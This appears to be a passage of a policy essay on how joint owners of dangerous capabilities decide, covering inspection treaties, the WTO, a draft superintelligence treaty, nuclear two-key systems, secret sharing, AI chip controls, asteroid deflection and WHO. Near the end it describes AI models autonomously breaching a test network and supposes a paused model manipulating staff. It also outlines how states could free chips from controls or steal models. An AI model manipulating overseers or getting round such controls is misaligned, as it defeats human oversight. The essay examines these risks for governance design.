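An inspection does less harm than sanctions if the suspicion is wrong, so the case for letting it proceed unless members stop it is stronger. The Chemical Weapons Convention applies this rule to challenge inspections, which a member state can demand at any site in another member state's territory. To stop an inspection, three quarters of the convention's Executive Council, or 31 of its 41 members, must vote against it within 12 hours. They may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. The accuser and the accused may not vote.

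Under the chemical weapons treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless at least 31 of the 41 council members vote against it, so a request needs the support or indifference of 11 members (27%). Under the test-ban treaty, at least 30 of the 51 council members (59%) must vote for an inspection. The figure of 30 was a compromise between the United States, which wanted a simple majority, and China, which wanted two thirds.

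No state has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Governments rarely explain why they don't make a request, but there are several likely reasons:

- The accuser may have to reveal intelligence to make a convincing case.
- The accused state can delay access to the site for up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country and may shield some areas from view. If the inspectors then find nothing, the accused state can present itself as cleared.
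- The accused state, or an ally, may demand an inspection in return.
- Governments have less confrontational options. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, for example, Britain asked the convention's inspectors to analyse samples in England and did not demand access to a Russian site.

The easy vote has therefore not been enough to produce inspections, because a government still has to request one and accept the consequences. The possibility of an inspection may still deter violations, but no one can tell from the absence of requests whether it does.

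The test-ban treaty's inspections have not been used because the treaty is not in force. It takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine have not, including China, the United States and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Each of the 44 in effect has a veto over the whole system. The treaty's monitoring stations detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, but no council existed to order an inspection, and North Korea had not joined the treaty.

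### The World Trade Organization's experience

The World Trade Organization (WTO) regularly used a reversed default for almost 25 years. Under the previous trade agreement, members adopted rulings on trade disputes by consensus, so the losing country could block a ruling against itself. Under the WTO's rules, which took effect in 1995, members adopt a ruling unless all of them agree to reject it, a rule known as reverse consensus. Adoption is practically automatic because the winner would have to join in rejecting a ruling in its favor. Members have never rejected a ruling this way.

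A country that lost could still appeal to the Appellate Body, which had seven judges and needed three to hear a case. Members appointed the judges by ordinary consensus. The United States blocked the reappointment of one judge in 2016 and began blocking all new appointments the following year. In December 2019 the number of judges fell to one, and the last judge's term ended in November 2020.

This gave the losing country its veto back. Members may not adopt a ruling while an appeal is pending, so the losing country can block the ruling by filing an appeal that nobody can hear. The reverse consensus rule is still in force, but it applies only to rulings that reach a vote.

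The American government argued that the judges had exceeded their powers, treated their earlier rulings as binding precedents and missed the 90-day limit for appeals. Other members shared some of these concerns, especially about the deadline. Under reverse consensus, members had no practical way to correct a ruling, because even a large majority could not reject it. That probably made blocking appointments more attractive to a powerful member unhappy with several rulings. The rule might have lasted longer if, say, three quarters of the members could overturn a ruling.

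In 2020 the European Union, China and several other members agreed to use arbitrators for appeals in disputes with each other. This restores binding results in those disputes, but not in disputes with the United States, which did not join.

Russia and China exploited the same kind of weakness when they kept the Iran panel from starting work. Owners who adopt a reversed default therefore need to protect appointments, budgets and mandates as well. They could let officials stay in office until members agree on successors, or renew a budget automatically at last year's level. But a member that benefits from the current officials can then keep them in place by refusing to agree on anyone else.

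### A draft agreement on superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, has drafted a treaty that combines fast action by officials with vetoes for the most powerful states. The treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is meant to stop countries from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until they can do so safely. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

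The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones would be unrestricted. Anyone with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research that makes AI more capable or violations harder to detect.

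A Coalition Technical Body would run the system from day to day, under a director-general with a four-year term. An Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would oversee it. The council would act by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. Other countries could join the treaty without getting a seat. MIRI's *Summary* notes that the council might never have more than its two original members.

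The director-general would also have emergency powers. If waiting would create a security risk, the director-general could immediately, without a vote, change the computing thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring or the limits on research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, so either country could end it at that point by doing nothing.

The draft does not make clear whether the United States or China could veto an emergency change within the 30 days. It gives each a veto over the technical body's decisions, with no explicit exception for emergencies. If the veto applies at once, an emergency change lasts only until one of them objects. The draft also leaves unclear whether the director could reissue the change when it lapses. Owners who adopt such a power should settle both points in advance, since they are likely to disagree about them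 in the first real emergency.

The effect of a disagreement between the two countries depends on the decision.

| Decision | Who must agree | If the United States and China disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Start a training run of 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Inspectors from both countries | The run does not start |
| Keep an emergency change after 30 days | Both | The change lapses |
| Inspect a suspected site at short notice | Both | No inspection |
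| Find that a country has violated the treaty | Both | No finding |
| Appoint a director-general or adopt a budget | Both | No new director or budget |
| Use force against a dangerous AI project | Any member state, with credible evidence | The state may act anyway |

For training runs, deadlock is the cautious outcome because it stops a dangerous model from being trained, even though a company may lose a useful one. The draft takes the same approach to chips by requiring the owner to switch them off if the technical body can't verify what they are doing.

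Deadlock over the computing threshold, however, weakens the treaty. Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the treaty from short-term pressure to relax its limits, because either country can refuse. But a fixed threshold becomes less strict as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year, as an estimate in the paper suggests, the limit of 10^24 operations would have to drop to about 1.1 × 10^23 after two years to stay as strict. The treaty's restrictions on research might slow this progress, but a country that wanted looser limits could still get them gradually by blocking every update.

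Reversing the default would fix this. An emergency tightening could stay in force until both countries voted to end it, perhaps with a limit on how far the director could lower a threshold. An unnecessary restriction would prevent some useful AI models from being built, but a dangerous training run might be impossible to undo. However, one country and a sympathetic director could then hold back the other country's AI industry, and both governments might refuse to sign on those terms.

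The inspection rule is harder to defend. Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which proceed unless members vote to stop them, but their MIRI draft requires consensus instead. The United States or China could stop an inspection of its own data centre with a single vote, because the draft, unlike the convention, does not require the accused country to abstain. The inspected country must also approve the inspectors.

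Scher and colleagues reduce this problem by having each of the two countries do its own verification, with full access to the technical body's information, so each could learn a good deal about the other without a vote. But satellites and informants may leave doubts that only a visit could settle, and the draft allows a country to act on "credible evidence" alone.

Any member state could then sabotage or bomb the facility, after trying milder measures if there was time. Scher and colleagues argue that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty permits, and that written limits and a public justification may restrain them. The council would review each attack afterwards but could condemn it only by consensus. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre after China had blocked an inspection, the United States could block any finding that the attack was unjustified.

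## Keys, locks and custody

A state that loses a vote under the MIRI draft could still bomb a data centre with its own aircraft. Similarly, joint owners' decision rule settles who may use the capability, but a member who can use it without the others can break the rule whenever it chooses.

Suppose a strike needs four of the five owners' votes but A has custody of every launcher. If A seizes them and follows only its own judgement, then with the error rates used earlier it fires on 10% of false reports, about 200 times as many as under the four-vote rule. If A never fires without the required votes but withholds the launchers whenever it doubts a report, the owners miss 15% of real threats instead of 8%.

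To enforce the rule physically, the owners would have to set up the system so that any four of them can operate it but no three can. Governments and cryptographers have partly solved this problem by spreading a capability among countries, fitting it with two keys, or splitting the code that unlocks it.

### Spreading the plants

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report relied on similar plants and stockpiles in other countries to protect against a country seizing the atomic plants on its soil. If one country seized its plants, the others could take over theirs and prepare for atomic war too. The report did not expect its proposed Authority to defend a plant against the country around it, and said a United Nations guard could be "little more than a token" (Atomic Archive text).

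The board wanted the Authority's charter to fix a "strategic balance" in the location of plants, so that the balance would hold even if the United Nations collapsed. The plants would also have generated electricity, so countries short of power would have competed for them. Countries would have been given plants on security grounds, but each host could have chosen the site and used the power. The board also wanted to keep stocks of bomb material small and, where possible, in a form unsuitable for weapons. This was partly why it expected a year's warning after a seizure.

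Dispersal reduces what a state gains by seizing the plants it hosts, but it does not prevent a seizure, and it risks setting off an arms race in which every host does the same. States without a plant get no protection unless an ally has one. More hosts also make it more likely that at least one will seize its plants, as with the unilateralist's curse. Dividing plants equally among countries can also leave blocs with unequal shares. If the Authority had divided its plants equally among the eleven members of the Security Council, the Soviet Union and Poland would have had two shares and the other members nine.

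The Soviet Union would also have had to wait for its share. According to Atomic Archive, the board assured American readers that the United States would have plants on its territory throughout the transition, so a breakdown at any point would leave the country "in a favorable position".

Spreading identical plants across countries works because a country with one plant in ten has only a tenth of the capacity. It would be a poor way to protect something when one copy is enough, such as an AI model. Owners could instead give each country a different part, so that no country has a working whole. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a study of controls built into AI chips, suggest that states could deliberately divide the chip supply chain this way. They note that no state can currently make the most advanced chips alone. Dividing the parts makes seizure less useful, but it also makes it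 easier for each country to stop production by withholding its part.

### Two keys on the Thor missiles

On 22 February 1958 Britain and the United States agreed to station American Thor missiles in Britain. There were eventually 60, each with a 1.44-megaton warhead and a range of 1,500 miles. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) describes how the two governments shared control. The Royal Air Force operated the missiles, while American officers had custody of the warheads. A British officer's key started the launch sequence and an American officer's key armed the warhead. Each officer received orders from his own government through a separate channel.

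The two keys physically enforced unanimity between Britain and the United States, so either country could block the use of the missiles. But the British key had no effect on American weapons based elsewhere, so it could not keep Britain out of a nuclear war that the United States started with those weapons. The British crews depended on the United States for training as well as for the second key. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they were trained by the American detachment that looked after the warheads.

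The need for speed weakened American custody. The original plan was to store the warheads separately and fit them in a crisis. This would have taken 57 hours from a central store, or 24 hours from the main missile bases, and British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack. With the warheads already fitted, a missile could be ready in 15 minutes. The decision to fit them came in May 1960, despite a warning to the US Secretary of State, Christian Herter, that this strained the meaning of exclusive custody. If holding one of two keys amounted to custody of the warhead, Britain could claim custody too.

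The locks also had faults. In 1960 an RAF officer accidentally armed a missile by leaning on the American keyway, and American engineers had to fix the fault throughout the force. Another officer recalled that finding ways round the two keys was "a game we all played", apparently to expose weaknesses. Thor never had permissive action links, locks that open only with a code, so Twigge and Scott think that a British crew might have been able to arm a missile in a crisis. The British veto was more secure because only one American serviceman took part in a launch, and they consider it virtually inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden it.

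The last Thors left service in August 1963.

### NATO's bombs in Europe

European allies have less control over the American bombs in Europe today than Britain had over the Thors. Majnemer (2025), in *A Nuclear Veto?*, estimates that there are about 100 of these bombs, in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. All have permissive action links, and NATO describes American control and custody of them as "absolute". Allied pilots would deliver some of the bombs in a war, but only after the United States had released them. Alberque (2026), in *The History, Law and Governance of NATO Nuclear Sharing*, explains that the United States developed this arrangement partly to comply with its own non-proliferation laws.

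The allies cannot use the bombs without the United States, but it is much less clear that they can stop the United States from using them. On paper they can, because NATO's policy since 2022 has required approval from its Nuclear Planning Group, which includes every ally except France and decides by consensus. Italy also has a written agreement with the United States from 1962 that the two governments will decide jointly on the use of American weapons stored in Italy.

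Allies that do not host bombs could refuse to refuel American aircraft or to attack enemy air defences, but American forces could do both themselves. A host has more power where its own pilots would fly the mission. At Ghedi in Italy, Italian crews would deliver the 10 to 15 bombs, and their government could order them to stay on the ground. At Aviano, also in Italy, American crews would deliver 20 to 30. The United States could remove the bombs from Ghedi and use its own aircraft. To stop the mission, Italy would then have to close its airspace or obstruct American forces on its territory, and Majnemer considers it unclear whether any host would do that.

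According to Majnemer, if allies had a reliable veto, Russia might doubt that NATO would ever use the bombs, but without one, the United States could start a nuclear war from an ally's territory against that ally's will. Canada faced the same problem in the 1960s with American nuclear weapons meant for shooting down Soviet bombers. It obtained a right of joint authorisation over the objections of its own military, which thought two keys too slow for air defence. In 1965 it agreed that the American-Canadian air defence commander could bypass its approval in an emergency such as a Soviet attack on North America, which was the situation Canada had the weapons for.

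Moving the weapons to new host countries could change how the practical veto works. In June, *US may consider placing nukes in Poland, Baltic States, report says* (Höller, 2026) reported that discussions about new hosts were under way but no agreement was imminent. Poland and the Baltic states are more exposed to Russia than the present hosts and might be readier to approve a launch. In a survey that Majnemer cites, most respondents in Germany and the Netherlands, both present hosts, opposed using nuclear weapons even in response to a Russian nuclear strike.

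### Splitting a secret

Locks and keys become impractical for larger groups. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, begins with eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. Each possible group of five requires a separate lock that none of the five can open but each of the other six can, so the cabinet needs 462 locks and each scientist must carry 252 keys. Even the five owners would need ten locks, and six keys each, to ensure that a cabinet opened only when at least three of them were present.

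Shamir, a cryptographer, found a way to split a code into pieces instead. Suppose the code is 7, and any two of three holders should be able to rebuild it. Someone takes a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7 and chooses its slope at random, for instance 4:

y = 7 + 4x

Each of the three holders receives one point on the line, with heights of 11, 15 and 19 at x = 1, 2 and 3. Any two of them can work out the line. The first and third holders, for example, see that it rises by 8 over two steps, so its slope is 4. Going back one step from 11 gives the code, 7, which is the line's height at x = 0. A holder with only one point cannot work out the code, because a line through that point can meet the vertical axis at any height.

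With ordinary whole numbers, the second holder could still tell that the code is odd, because 15 minus twice a whole number is always odd. Shamir prevents this by keeping only the remainders after division by a prime number larger than both the code and the number of holders. If the prime is 17, the third piece becomes 2 and the other two stay the same. Every code from 0 to 16 is then equally likely to someone with only one piece.

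To require three holders, the group uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. For a threshold of k, it uses a curve of the form

y = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹,

where s is the secret code and the other coefficients are random. Giving some members several points produces weighted voting. The group can also replace all the pieces from time to time by choosing a new curve through the same code, so that a thief cannot slowly collect enough old ones. With 2k − 1 pieces, it can lose k − 1 and still recover the code, while a thief with k − 1 of the rest learns nothing. The bounds on capture and obstruction lead to the same group size.

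The method protects the code only until the holders first reassemble it. Shamir imagines a company machine that combines three executives' pieces, signs a cheque and destroys the rebuilt key. If A operated the machine and secretly kept a copy, A could act alone from then on. Whoever chose the original curve could also act alone. Joint owners therefore need a machine they have all inspected, and preferably a new code after each use. They must also make sure the code is the only way to operate the weapon, since A might be able to rewire a launcher in its custody.

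### Who signs the rules for AI chips

Aarne and Petrie consider how states could apply a threshold to computing. Each AI chip would have an extra processor in a tamper-resistant casing, a design they call a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. The processor could, for example, block the training of a model above a certain size unless the model had passed safety checks. It would accept new rules only if they carried digital signatures from the states that govern the system. A country could then keep custody of its chips but could not change their rules alone.

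In the basic design, a few approvers, probably major states or blocs, must all sign any change to the rules. Smaller states could act together as one approver. Because every approver has a veto, none can use the rules against another. But the veto also lets the approver most willing to take risks limit how strict the rules become, and a larger group takes longer to agree while the technology keeps advancing.

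The main alternative is a k-of-n vote, possibly weighted by state. Aarne and Petrie argue that major states would find this unacceptable unless each had enough votes to block a change alone. Otherwise, the other states could agree on a rule that slowed down the chips or models used mainly by one country, perhaps to make it share its technology. A state with enough votes to block any change would in effect be an approver.

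The paper puts that share at n − k votes, but a state needs one more. If a change requires 67 votes out of 100, a state with 33 leaves exactly 67 for the others. It needs 34, or n − k + 1. Only two states can have that many. For m states to have a blocking share each, the threshold has to satisfy

m × (n − k + 1) ≤ n.

Three such states need a threshold of at least 68 votes, and five need at least 81. At these minimum thresholds, the rest of the world would have at most one vote. Each additional major state that insists on a blocking share raises the threshold toward unanimity or leaves fewer votes for everyone else.

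Aarne and Petrie also offer an argument against giving major states this protection. A supermajority that can overrule any single state could prevent one country from using AI to concentrate power in its own hands. States might agree to this if they were uncertain enough about which of them it would be used against. But there is little such uncertainty, because the United States and China already lead in AI and can guess whom the others would want to restrain. The argument is more likely to persuade countries that do not expect to catch up.

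Rules that expire create a further difficulty. Aarne and Petrie propose that each version of the rules expire after a set time, such as three months, so that nobody can keep using an outdated one. A chip without a current version would lock itself, so any approver could threaten to shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. They suggest letting a majority of approvers extend the existing version. With three approvers, two could still use this threat against the third. If one signature were enough for an extension, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones in its own data centres.

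### Lost keys, bypasses and copies

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research held an online election whose results could be decrypted only with the keys of all three trustees. One trustee lost his key, so the association voided the election, according to Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. It then started a new election in which any two of the three keys would be enough, according to heise online's *WTF*. If each trustee independently has a 5% chance of losing a key, a three-key rule fails 14% of the time and a two-key rule 0.7%. In return, the association accepted that two dishonest trustees could read the votes without the third.

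An enemy can also destroy keys on purpose. If the five owners' system needs four keys, killing or cutting off two holders disables it. The owners could hide spare keys, but a thief could steal them.

A state that finds a way round the lock gains an advantage over those still bound by it. Aarne and Petrie describe how a state could free its own chips from the controls, then refuse to sign new rules, which would shut down everyone else's chips. To guard against hidden weaknesses in the design, they suggest that each chip contain a processor from each of two rival blocs and lock itself if the two gave different results. They also propose detailed tests on one in every 1,000 finished chips. This gives a 63% chance of testing at least one of 1,000 tampered chips, but only a 0.1% chance of testing a single tampered chip, which may be all a thief needs to extract a powerful AI model.

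The seizure of an atomic plant would have been obvious, but the owners of a model might never notice its theft, because copying the files leaves the original running as before. The owners would still have all their keys and could vote to restrict the original or switch it off, but neither would affect the copy. Even if the thief returned the files, the owners could not be sure that no other copies existed.

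A rival may not need a model's files, because developers can reproduce some of its abilities through distillation, which means training a weaker model on its answers. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reported in September that American companies were increasingly concerned about this. Companies may be able to stop direct attempts fairly easily, but keeping rivals from buying records of conversations from third parties is harder.

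A copied model still needs chips to run on. Aarne and Petrie accept that some people would get small numbers of uncontrolled chips, but expect controls on the rest to cover the most powerful models. Joint owners of a model would therefore need to control most of the world's advanced chips as well as the model's files. As methods improve, a thief will need fewer chips to do the same harm.

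## Choosing rules for shared defence systems

Controls on who can use a shared system matter even when it is built only for defence, because the means to stop a threat to everyone can usually hurt someone as well. A system that can halt a dangerous AI project can also halt a rival's harmless one. Astronomers have argued about the same problem for decades, because a spacecraft that can push an asteroid away from the Earth might also push one towards it.

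### The asteroid deflection dilemma

In *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, the astronomers Sagan and Ostro (1994) compared the risk of an asteroid impact with the risk that someone misuses the means of preventing it. They estimated that an asteroid 1.5 kilometres across would probably kill more than a billion people. But such impacts happen only once in a few hundred thousand years, so Sagan and Ostro put the risk for the next century at one in a few thousand.

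The defence they had in mind was a series of nuclear explosions near the asteroid. Each would nudge it, and astronomers would measure its new path before the next. The same explosions could push a harmless asteroid onto a collision course. This would be harder than deflecting a dangerous one, but not by orders of magnitude. With about 60 megatons, for example, someone could steer the asteroid 1991 OA into Earth in 2070.

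Better telescopes would give an attacker more asteroids to choose from. In 1994 astronomers knew of about 100 kilometre-sized asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit, and perhaps one of these a century would come close enough to redirect. There were probably around 2,000 in total, so if astronomers found them all, there would be one close enough about every five years.

Sagan and Ostro supported the search for asteroids but opposed building a deflection system until astronomers found an asteroid that was going to hit Earth. They expected decades of warning, so they saw little harm in waiting. They did not think joint ownership would make a standing system safe. They considered it "wildly unrealistic at present" to give the technology to many nations so that they could check one another, or to reserve it for the United Nations.

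Nautilus' *Should We Really Be Messing with Asteroid Orbits* reports Sagan's estimate that the chance of needing to deflect a natural threat is about 1 in 10,000 in any 50 years. If misuse would do as much harm as a natural impact, a standing deflection system makes people safer only if the chance of misuse is below 1 in 10,000 over the same period, or about 1 in 500,000 a year. No set of keys or inspectors has been in use long enough to prove that the chance of misuse is that low.

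Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, from an organisation that advises donors, argues, however, that the danger is not a pressing concern. An asteroid would make a poor weapon for most purposes, because it might take years to arrive, astronomers could see its path change, and a state with the necessary warheads could fire them at its enemy instead. Sagan and Ostro had anticipated part of this reply. They accepted that many countries would watch an asteroid on a close approach, but doubted that all of them would share their data or detect explosions 300 million kilometres away. They also worried about a leader bent on indiscriminate killing, who would not care where the asteroid fell.

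The more damaging reply is that waiting for a threat could leave too little time to build and test a spacecraft. Decades of warning may be realistic for kilometre-sized objects, which are easy to see, but an asteroid large enough to destroy a city can be discovered only a few years before it might hit. A modest system would also be hard to misuse. In 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft changed the orbit of the small asteroid Dimorphos by crashing into it, without any explosives. An impactor of that size could make a weapon of an asteroid only if the asteroid was small and already going to pass very close. The dilemma is therefore serious for a standing fleet of nuclear deflectors but much less so for one or two spacecraft like DART.

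### Who decides about asteroids

Two groups have handled asteroid threats since 2014. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) connects observatories and the centres that calculate orbits. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings space agencies together to plan possible missions. IAWN and SMPAG's *Status report* traces both groups to recommendations that the UN General Assembly welcomed in December 2013. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018) sets out the thresholds for action that the groups have agreed on.

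| Action | Chance of impact | Size | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Above 1% | Above 10 metres | Any |
| Countries plan for an impact on the ground | Above 10% | Above 20 metres | Within 20 years |
| SMPAG plans possible missions | Above 1% | Above 50 metres | Within 50 years |

SMPAG describes the 1% threshold for warnings as a compromise between alarming people unnecessarily and warning them too late. Planning on the ground starts later because astronomers first need to narrow down where the asteroid might fall. The minimum asteroid size for ground planning is low because an object about 18 metres across had surprising effects when it exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013. Missions need an early start because the agencies would like to send a spacecraft to study the asteroid before they try to move it.

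These thresholds work much like automatic triggers, but they lead only to warnings and plans, and nobody has the authority to order a deflection. Byers, Boley and Hook (2023), in *Planetary Defence Decision Tree*, conclude that planetary defence has no clear decision-making structure. SMPAG's 18 agencies decide by consensus, so one of them could block even a recommendation, and governments could ignore any recommendation the agencies made. If one agency refused to cooperate, the others could carry on informally without it. Camacho-Lara, who helped set up both groups, thinks a clearly defined process may never exist because so many nations and organisations will be involved.

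The Security Council could take control by declaring the asteroid a threat to international peace and security. It could then give binding orders and authorise a nuclear explosion in space, which many experts believe would otherwise be illegal. Byers and colleagues point out that the Council can act quickly, as when it adopted a resolution the day after the September 2001 attacks on New York and Washington. But any permanent member could veto the deflection. The General Assembly could then recommend it, and a state with its own rocket could go ahead despite the veto. Custody would matter as much as votes, because the agencies in SMPAG own spacecraft but in most nuclear states the armed forces hold the warheads.

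Members may also disagree about which way to push an asteroid. In a 2023 exercise, the shortest way to make an imaginary asteroid miss the Earth was to move it east. If the push fell short, the asteroid would have landed in one of several African countries that had not been at risk before. A push to the west had to move it more than twice as far, but a shortfall would have endangered fewer people, in the southern United States and north-western Mexico. If the United States had decided alone, it could have protected its own people by endangering a larger number of Africans. Such a decision would be capture of the system even if the threat were real and the aim were to save lives.

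A veto for every country on the asteroid's new path would prevent this, but it might also prevent any deflection. Byers and colleagues recommend reaching an agreement before anyone finds a threatening asteroid. That is good advice, because governments that don't yet know whose territory will be at risk have more reason to choose a fair rule.

### What a launch at 1% would have done

On 27 December 2024 astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4, and calculations soon showed it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. On 29 January 2025 IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) warned the UN and the planning group of a 1.3% chance of impact, the network's first official warning of this kind. The figures for the other dates come from IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025).

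| Date in 2025 | Estimated chance of impact |
|---|---|
| 27 January | 1.2% |
| 29 January | 1.3% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 21 February | Below 1% |
| 23 February | 0.004% |

The estimate rose because the observations were getting better. At first, astronomers knew only that the asteroid would cross a long strip of space that included the Earth. As they shortened the strip, the Earth took up a larger share of it, so the estimated chance of an impact went up. Then new measurements placed the Earth outside the strip, and the chance fell almost to zero.

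*Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) reports that a full moon stopped all observations from 9 to 15 February. By then the asteroid was so faint that only large telescopes could follow it. Observations with these telescopes in the second half of the month ruled out the impact. The network helped astronomers share the scarce telescope time while making sure that more than one observatory checked the result.

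Suppose the owners of a deflection system had set it to launch automatically when the chance of impact reached 1%. If a spacecraft had been ready, it would have left for 2024 YR4 in late January, and the reason for the mission would have disappeared about 25 days later. *Preliminary Analysis into the Feasibility of Missions to Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025) found many launch windows, so a route would have been available. If the owners could still command the spacecraft, they could have steered it past the asteroid and lost only the cost of the mission. If the trigger also controlled the collision, the spacecraft would have hit an asteroid that was going to miss the Earth. Because the asteroid's path was still uncertain, a push meant to move it away from the Earth could have moved it closer.

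The false activation would have been to be expected, because most alarms at such a low threshold are false, as in the earlier example of rare threats. If the estimates are reliable, only about one in 100 asteroids whose estimated chance of impact reaches 1% will hit. About ten of the 100 will go on to reach 10%, and about two will reach 50%. Launching at 1% therefore means 99 unnecessary missions for each necessary one, compared with nine at 10% and one at 50%.

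Even so, launching at a 1% chance of impact would be defensible on cost alone, because a mission costs hundreds of millions of dollars and a destroyed city costs far more. The better argument for waiting is that the owners had almost eight years, so a few more weeks of observation barely reduced their chance of success, and those weeks showed that no mission was needed.

That argument has a limit. IAWN expected 2024 YR4 to be too faint to observe from the Earth between April 2025 and 2028. If the chance of impact had still been 3% in April, the owners might have had to choose between launching on poor evidence and losing three of their eight years. The James Webb Space Telescope could have eased the problem, because it observed the asteroid in February 2026. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) used those observations to show that the asteroid will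 also miss the Moon, passing about 22,900 kilometres away. Owners of an asteroid defence should probably settle who can claim time on such telescopes before they decide who can launch.

### Epidemics and the World Health Organization

Governments have less time to respond to epidemics than to asteroids, and they have given one official the power to declare an emergency. Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds almost every country, the director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO) decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern". The director-general must first consult a committee of experts but does not have to follow its advice. The affected country can give its views but has no veto.

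The committee on the new coronavirus met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and split almost evenly. Some members thought it was too early to declare an emergency with so few cases outside China. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not declare one. The committee met again on 30 January and advised a declaration, which Tedros made the same day. In the week between the meetings, confirmed cases in China had risen from fewer than 600 to more than 7,700. Some of the increase came from better testing, but any rule that waits for agreement works badly when confirmed cases can grow thirteenfold in a week.

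An independent panel later concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by the first meeting. The rules would have let Tedros act then, so the delay came from his reluctance to overrule divided experts, not from a high threshold. In July 2022, however, he declared an emergency over mpox even though committee members opposed it nine to six. One person can decide quickly, but the decision then depends heavily on that person's nerve and on how much pressure governments can apply.

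WHO can use such a low threshold because a declaration does little harm by itself. The accompanying recommendations, on matters such as travel and testing, are not binding and expire after three months unless the director-general renews them. The weakness, as with a General Assembly vote, is that governments still control the hospitals, borders and vaccine factories. The independent panel called February 2020 a lost month because so many governments waited after the COVID-19 declaration.

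The split committee of January 2020 had also complained that it could only say yes or no, and asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. Amended regulations, in force since 19 September 2025, instead add a level above the existing one. The director-general can now declare a "pandemic emergency" if a disease is spreading widely, or is likely to, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. This may help governments tell a pandemic from a regional outbreak, but it would not have helped a committee that wanted to raise a milder alarm earlier.

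The amendments took effect for every country that did not reject them within ten months. The United States was among those that rejected them. This procedure lets the rules change without everyone's consent, but it leaves different countries with different rules.

### Hours instead of years

A system to monitor and halt dangerous AI may have much less time than either WHO or the asteroid network. In November 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested whether AI models could break into a simulated company network without human help. Its staff had spent five months building and securing the network, and had not planted a way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

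Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times and costs.

| Model | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows 12 hours for stopping an inspection, which would have been too long even if a council had learned of the attack when it began. A council able to meet within a day could have interrupted a typical attack by GPT-6 Astra, but not one by its successor. An attacker could also try many networks at once, because a hundred typical attacks would cost less than $17,000.

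A real attack may be slower than these times suggest. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Defenders who noticed the intruder might have slowed it down or shut it out. The institute had also switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public from using the model this way. But anyone who stole the model could remove its safeguards too, and a shared defence system would exist largely for such cases.

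No international body can currently order an AI developer to stop a training run or switch off a model everywhere. The closest thing to a shared power is the European Commission's ability to restrict a general-purpose model, or have it withdrawn from the market, on behalf of 27 states. This does not stop a company from using the model in its own data centres elsewhere. National testing institutes cooperate through an international network, and the UN has a scientific panel on AI, but both can only study and advise. The British institute finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November. OpenAI released the model within about a week, and the institute published its results on 1 December.

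A proposal for a single national project suggests how a shared system could combine fast and slow decisions. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines that the US government has taken control of developing the most advanced AI. A civilian board of technical experts overseeing the project could make low-risk, reversible decisions by simple majority, such as approving new ways to test models. It would need a supermajority for decisions that might be irreversible, such as using a new model inside the project or resuming training after a pause.

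Pausing would be far easier than resuming. Any member of the technical staff who suspected serious danger could order an immediate halt to a training run. A designated colleague would carry out the order and avoid contact with the model so that it could not manipulate them. The person who asked for the pause would report to the project's auditors and risk monitors within the hour. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, up to the board. Toyota similarly lets any factory worker stop the production line.

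Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that someone could sabotage the project by pretending to be worried about safety. Requiring senior approval after an hour limits the damage. Allowing staff only to request a pause would prevent sabotage but might be too slow.

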